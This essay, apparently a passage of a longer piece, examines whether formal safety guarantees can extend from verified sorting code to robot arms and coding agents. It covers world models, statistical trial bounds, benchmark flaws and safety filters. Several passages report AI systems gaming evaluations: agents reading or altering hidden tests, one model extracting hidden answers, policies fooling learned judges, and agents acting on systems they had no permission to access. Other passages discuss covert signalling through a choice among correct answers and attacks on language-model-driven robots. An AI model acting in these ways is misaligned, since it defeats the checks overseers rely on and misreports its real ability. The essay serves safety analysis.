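The main objection is that proving something about a model does not prove it about the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers criticisms by Andrew Dickson, who gives the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had guarantees about its onboard software but none about the landing, which could have failed because of one defective transistor.

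Defenders of the proposal reply that a model can be useful without being exact, provided that it errs on the safe side. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the model allows everything that can really happen, then a proof that everything it allows is safe also covers reality. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation. Like AlphaDev's restricted search, it rules out some good options along with the bad ones. For example, the defenders suggest screening viruses by checking whether any viral protein could let the virus into a human cell, and concede that this would also reject some useful gene therapies.

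A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that such models are feasible if they must be non-vacuous. The condition matters because a model that allows anything to happen is sound, but no system would ever pass a check against it. Another commenter asks how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, given that the proposal is meant for systems that may be able to manipulate people. The post does not answer that question, but it says the approach suits areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids, and is not promising for chatbots.

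Dalrymple and colleagues give two further answers to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that people could read and check such a model, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that accuracy and interpretability may conflict. The second is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a real advantage, but people who rely on ordinary testing don't usually claim to have a guarantee, so it is fair to hold this proposal to a higher standard.

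Some of the replies reduce what has to be proved. In one design, a capable but untrusted controller runs a machine, with a simple, trusted controller in reserve. The verifier only has to show that the machine will stay in a state from which the simple controller can recover for the next couple of steps. If it can't, the simple controller takes over. This answers the complaint that guarantees would hold only for short periods. But the simple controller and the limits of what it can recover from still need a model that people trust.

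Another reply concerns hidden messages. A very capable system might meet the specification but choose among the correct answers to serve some other purpose. The proposed defence is to require a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the system can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information.

A list of integers has only one correct sorted order, but many programs produce it. Ullrich and Hack found 5,602 kernels of the minimum length for three elements, and a system free to choose among them could convey about 12 bits of information through its choice. That is harmless here, and a rule such as "take the first correct kernel in alphabetical order" would remove the freedom. But for a long program, hardly anyone could prove that no correct program came before it in that order.

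The defenders' case is strongest for software, where a world model is often unnecessary and the main obstacle used to be the labour of writing proofs. They expected AI to take over much of that labour, and later results have supported them. The reply to the critics mentions success rates on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, rising from 26% to 63% in a year, and Ganguly and colleagues now cite reports of systems reaching 100%. Dickson had accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but he had doubts about the earlier work of modelling and specification. The weak specifications that language models have written since then suggest that he was right to worry.

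## Why robot and agent tasks have no comparable check

Four conditions made a complete check of sorting kernels possible. When a robot arm learns to sort parcels into bins, each condition fails or holds only in part, even though the job sounds much like sorting a list. The same is true of a software agent that fixes programs, although it comes closer to meeting them.

### A robot arm that sorts parcels

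A robot arm might sort parcels from a belt into bins according to their labels. A neural network, called a policy, turns camera images and force-sensor readings into the arm's movements. Unlike AlphaDev's network, the policy does the sorting itself, so a check would have to cover the network and everything it might encounter.

The obvious specification for a parcel-sorting arm is that every parcel ends up in the right bin. An arm could meet it and still crush a box, block an aisle with goods it has knocked over, or hit a worker who reaches across the belt. Amazon's engineers had to deal with such side effects when they built a robot that packs items into fabric shelves. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) analyses 100,000 of the robot's attempts in a working warehouse.

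| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stored correctly, nothing dropped or damaged | 85.86% |
| Item not stored, but still safely in the gripper | 9.31% |
| Something fell to the floor | 3.77% |
| Damage | 0.24% |
| Other problems | 0.82% |

Human observers judged every attempt. Hudson and colleagues describe the last row as a "subjective catchall". It includes items that stick out of a shelf and elastic bands that do not close properly, which may cause trouble when the shelves move. People recognise such problems on sight, but nobody has defined them exactly enough for a machine to check. Engineers programmed most of this robot's movements and used learning mainly to interpret images, but the specification would be no easier to write for a robot that had learned everything.

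A task description can be inconsistent even about which bin to use. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) tests learned policies on industrial tasks, including one in which a robot separates rubbish from good items. The rubbish goes in the left bin according to one sentence of the description and in the right bin according to another.

The next difficulty is the number of different situations. Thirteen order patterns cover every input to a three-element kernel, but nobody has proved a comparable result for camera images. A neural network can respond to two almost identical images with different movements, and parcels that look the same may need different handling because one contains a book and the other a vase. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain.

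Contact makes this worse, especially with soft objects. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026) describes a robotics competition in which teams generally scored lowest on a parcel-scanning task, largely because their robots had to flip soft parcels. The result of a flip depends on how the parcel bends, how much it slips and where the gripper touches it, and a small variation can leave the parcel stuck halfway. The range of objects is also open-ended, since a single Amazon warehouse holds more than a million different items and new ones keep arriving.

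The arm's actions also change its later inputs. A sorting kernel receives its whole list at the start, and nothing it does affects the next list. If the arm drops a parcel, that parcel appears in the next image. *How to Better Train VLAs* explains why this is dangerous for policies that imitate human demonstrations. Once such a policy enters an unfamiliar situation, its choices become less reliable and may take it further from the situations in its training data. A complete check would therefore have to cover sequences of situations. If each movement could lead to only ten relevantly different situations, twenty movements would give 10²⁰ sequences.

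Some trials leave out part of this effect. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a policy that had to empty a bin of 30 bags. After each attempt, successful or not, the experimenters removed the bag the robot had tried to move. This makes failures easier to count, but on an unattended packing line a dropped bag would stay where it fell.

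A kernel does not change after it is checked, but companies have good reasons to keep retraining a policy. Gao and colleagues describe sixteen two-armed robots whose shared experience is used to improve the policy they all run. Freezing the policy after a check helps, but the same network produces different results if the camera shifts or the gripper wears.

Finally, the learning system must not be able to influence the checker. If a policy is rewarded when a second neural network judges from camera images that a parcel is in place, the policy may learn only to make the scene look right. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes a cup appear clean without cleaning it. A parcel-sorting arm might learn to lay an intact parcel over a crushed one. Gao and colleagues recommend using a different judge, other sensors or human labels for the final evaluation. Learned judges can also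 be inaccurate on new scenes. On one set of videos, a judge that Gao and colleagues discuss had a balanced accuracy of 99% on its training data and 62% on test data, where guessing would give 50%.

### A software agent that fixes a program

A software agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands. If someone tells it to fix a program, the whole task takes place inside a computer, and the result is code that people can examine before they use it. This task is much closer to the sorting case than the robot arm's task is.

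The specification is still a problem, because bug reports rarely specify exactly what a program should do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples from a widely used set of 500 repair tasks. In one, a user asks for a diagram tool to show variable types, with "something like" `a : String` in the output. In the other, a function that should find every solution of xⁿ = a mod p misses x = 0. The second report is precise enough for a thorough check, because for any given p a tester can try every x from 0 to p − 1 and compare the solutions with the function's output. But neither report states that the rest of the software must keep working, which every developer would take for granted.

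Ordinary software also has no complete test set. A repaired program may read files, wait for a network or depend on the date, and no theorem reduces all these conditions to a finite list of cases. An agent could write a proof for a small, self-contained function if someone had specified the function well.

The repaired code stays the same until someone edits it, so it can meet the condition that the program must not change. However, other developers may change the functions it calls. While the agent works, it faces the same difficulty as the robot arm, because each edit changes what it will see next. This matters more when the agent's job is to act directly, for example by making payments or deleting old records, because people then have no finished product to check before its actions take effect.

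An agent that can run commands can also try to read the hidden tests, change them or look up the answer. GenProg, which had far more limited abilities, deleted a file of correct answers. AI agents have also acted outside their test environments, on systems they had no permission to access.

### What trials without a failure show

Developers of robots and agents therefore rely on trials. Suppose the arm sorts N parcels without a failure, each with the same failure probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability of N successes in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. As *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* shows for medical trials, the upper limit for p with 95% confidence comes from setting this probability to 5%:

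(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/N, a run of N successes would happen less than 5% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the 3/N rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients.

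| Trials without a failure | Exact upper limit for the failure rate | 3/N |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | 23.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Thirteen tests are enough to prove that a three-element kernel is correct on all 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, but the robot arm could succeed in thirteen trials and still mishandle one parcel in five.

Accepting less confidence reduces the number of trials needed only a little. Showing that a policy fails at most 5% of the time takes 59 successes in a row at 95% confidence and, according to *CORE-RL* (2026), about 45 at 90% confidence.

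Very low failure rates take a very long time to establish. Amazon's workers store items on shelves more than 14 billion times a year. If robots took over all of this work and failed once in a million attempts, they would still fail 14,000 times a year. Engineers would need three million trials without a failure to support even that rate. One robot working 20 hours a day at 300 items an hour, the speed for which Hudson and colleagues designed theirs, would need 500 days to complete them. If the engineers retrained the policy during that time, they would strictly have to start counting again.

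### Counting the right thing

*Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* (Jungco, 2026) reports that four humanoid robots from Figure handled almost 50,000 small packages in nearly 40 hours, "with no reported failures". Taken at face value, this bounds the failure rate at 3/50,000, or about one in 17,000, under the 3/N rule, but the bound depends heavily on the rule's assumptions.

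But it is unclear what would have counted as a failure. Figure's *Scaling Helix*, which describes earlier work on the same kind of task, reports that the robot turned shipping labels the right way for scanning about 95% of the time. If the robots in the demonstration did no better, they turned about 2,500 labels the wrong way. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. The same advice applies here, particularly because Figure ran the demonstration itself.

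The 50,000 packages were not independent trials. The same few robots handled them at one site over two days, so a fault that depends on the lighting or the floor could have been absent from the whole run. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which proposes a set of simulated factory tasks, warns that jobs within a run depend on the state that earlier jobs left behind. It recommends either treating each run as one observation or accounting for the dependence. If each of Figure's four robots counted as a single trial, the upper limit would be 53%. A reasonable limit is lower than that, but surely higher than the one in 17,000 that comes from counting every package as an independent trial.

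The choice of objects matters in the same way. Suppose a team tests ten kinds of parcel 30 times each, with no failures. The 300 trials put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate for those ten kinds. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) argues that for kinds the robot has never seen, the sample size is the number of kinds tested. With N = 10, the limit is 26%.

The bound also holds only for the conditions that the trials sampled. Suppose the arm never fails on boxes but fails on one soft bag in ten. If 1% of the parcels are bags, its failure rate is 0.1%, and the chance of 300 successes in a row is 74%. After such a run, the team would correctly conclude that the rate is below 1%. If bags make up 30% of the parcels before the holidays, the failure rate rises to 3%, with no change to the arm or the policy. A kernel that has passed a complete test set sorts correctly whatever mix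 of lists it receives, even if an attacker chooses them. Random trials are also bad at finding rare faults, such as that of the 31-wire network that fails on a single zero-one input.

Sampling is still very useful for comparing methods. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) reports a test, over more than two million picks, of a learned method for choosing where to grip packages. It failed 20% less often than the previous method. Amazon can act on this result without a proof that no pick will ever fail. Small samples are much less informative. Gao and colleagues calculate that reliably distinguishing between success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials of each policy.

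### Faults in the tests for coding agents

These calculations assume that each trial receives the right score, which is often untrue for coding agents. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from bugs that developers have already fixed in open-source Python projects. The agent sees the bug report and the old code, but not the tests. Its repair must pass tests that fail on the old code and tests that check that other functions still work.

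OpenAI audited 138 of these tasks, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem description did not mention. For the diagram tool, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.
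- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions. For the equation solver, they covered two other bugs that the description left out.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500. Choosing tasks this way was also unlikely to reveal tests that accept wrong repairs, since a model would usually appear to solve tasks with such tests.

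The audit also found that some of the answers were in the models' training data. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Success on such a task is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new bug.

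OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set of tasks, SWE-bench Pro. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported similar faults in these tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of all the tasks. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

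If that estimate is right, a model that passed every sound task and failed every broken one would score 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete repairs, like the tests that accepted GenProg's empty list. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

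The 445 tasks that the filter did not flag received no such review, so some faults may have gone unnoticed. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent tester who checked the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

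### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

Better tests would not solve the whole problem, because an agent can also pass a good test by the wrong means. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced this difficulty in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January to 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take people eight hours or more.

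METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

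| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts gives such a wide interval because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Even the lowest could be too high if the model cheated in ways METR did not detect. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different result with slightly different prompts.

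### Proofs about small neural controllers

Some learned systems that act in the world come with proofs. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes proof methods for neural networks that control machines. The specification concerns the states of a plant model, which is a set of equations for how the machine responds to commands. A car's model might include its position and speed, and the specification might require a safe distance from the car in front.

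*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) distinguishes between checking a network alone and checking it as part of a controlled system. A check of the network alone might prove that it still classifies a particular image of a parcel correctly after any small change to the pixels, but that proof does not cover every image of a parcel. A check of the controlled system also accounts for how each of the network's commands changes its next input.

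The usual way to verify the whole system is reachability analysis, which calculates a set containing every state that the machine could reach. For example, say an arm starts between 20 and 40 centimetres from a wall. At each step, a one-neuron network moves the arm max(0, x − 10)/2 centimetres towards the wall, where x is its current distance from the wall in centimetres.

| | Actual range of distances | Range from simple bounds |
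|---|---|---|
| start | 20 to 40 | 20 to 40 |
| after one movement | 15 to 25 | 5 to 35 |
| after two movements | 12.5 to 17.5 | −7.5 to 35 |

The arm never gets closer than 10 centimetres to the wall. The simple bounds in the right-hand column don't prove this, because they combine the smallest starting distance with the largest movement, which happens only when the arm is far away. After two movements, they don't even rule out that the arm has gone through the wall. So a failed proof doesn't mean the controller is unsafe, just as djbsort's tools sometimes rejected correct code. Better methods track how distance and movement are related.

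Researchers can currently do this for fairly small systems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a tool called CLIPPER and tests it on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, covering nine systems with neural controllers. In each problem, the system has to reach a target while avoiding forbidden states. CLIPPER solved two of the largest problems, which have 12 and 6 state variables, while an established tool, CORA, did not. A camera image of only 100 by 100 pixels contains 10,000 numbers, and researchers would also need a model of how the images change when the arm moves.

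Such a proof applies to the real system only if its plant model is accurate. CLIPPER's analysis treats time as a series of steps, so it does not cover what happens between them. In the small example, if a sensor overstates every distance by 15 centimetres, an arm that starts at 20 centimetres hits the wall on its third movement. The proof is still correct for the equations, but they do not account for the sensor error.

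### Filters that override a learned policy

Another approach leaves the large network unverified and uses a safety filter to check each command before the arm carries it out. The filter lets safe commands through and changes or replaces the others. This resembles the sorting case, in which people checked what AlphaDev's network produced rather than the network itself, except that the filter has to run many times a second.

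One common type of filter uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the machine is from an unsafe state. Gao and colleagues give the general rule, which limits how fast this measure may fall as it gets close to zero. For an arm near an aisle, the measure could be the distance to the aisle in metres, and the rule could limit the arm's speed towards the aisle to twice that distance per second. At 10 centimetres, the limit is 0.2 metres per second, so if the policy asks for 0.6, the filter reduces it to 0.2. Under this rule the distance can keep shrinking but never reaches zero, whatever the policy asks for.

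The proof assumes that the filter has the correct distance and that the arm can slow down as fast as the rule requires. An arm swinging a heavy parcel may not be able to slow down that fast. The distance may also be out of date, because people move. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) notes that such a filter is "only as current as its hazard estimate". If the estimate is 0.2 seconds old and a worker is walking at 1.5 metres per second, the worker may be 30 centimetres closer than the filter calculates.

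Filters can work with policies far too large to verify, but each filter covers only the hazards that somebody has described. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) studies a filter that leaves the learned policy unchanged and uses the layout of the work area to guard against one electrical hazard, a connection between two battery terminals. A filter that kept the parcel-sorting arm away from people would not stop it from putting parcels in the wrong bins.

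More general methods quickly become impractical as the number of variables grows. Some filters calculate in advance whether the machine can still avoid harm from each point on a grid of possible states. With 100 values per variable, six variables give 10¹² points and twelve give 10²⁴. Approximations reduce the work, but Gao and colleagues warn that they may weaken the guarantee.

Hazards that are hard to describe with equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag, may need a learned filter. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested one on a real robot arm guided by cameras. The arm completed its task safely in 80% of trials, compared with 38% with an older kind of learned filter. The older filter prevented spills, but it also stopped the arm from lifting the bag. These results come from trials, and there is no proof that the new filter prevents every spill.

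Industry already uses simpler safeguards of this kind. International standards for robots that work alongside people describe systems that keep a protective distance, calculated from the robot's speed, its reaction and stopping times, and the uncertainty in its measurements. According to Gao and colleagues, a company must assess the whole installation under its actual working conditions to show that it meets a standard, so a proof about one filter is not enough.

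### Plans that are safe according to a map

Some systems check a robot's plan before it starts to move. Gao and colleagues describe RoboGuard, a safeguard for robots that take instructions through a language model. It uses a separate language model to turn general rules, such as "do not harm anyone", into exact rules for the current surroundings. If the robot's map shows a person in an area, the exact rule forbids entering it. An algorithm then makes sure the plan obeys every rule.

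In tests with instructions designed to make the robot behave dangerously, RoboGuard reduced the attacks' success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%. Attacks adapted to RoboGuard succeeded in 2.5% to 5.2% of cases.

The algorithm can guarantee that a plan follows the exact rules in the world as the map describes it. This is a small version of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, with the map as the world model. The guarantee does not cover hazards that nobody wrote a rule for, mistakes in turning the general rules into exact ones, or people missing from the map.

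A related method, shielding, applies the same idea to single actions. It uses a simplified model of the surroundings to block any action that could break the rules or lead to a later violation. In a simple grid of rooms, the model can match reality closely. Gao and colleagues consider a close match much harder to achieve for tasks with a lot of physical contact. A shield can prove that a parcel won't enter the aisle if the gripper holds on to it, but the simplified model leaves out the forces that determine whether a soft, slippery bag stays in the gripper.
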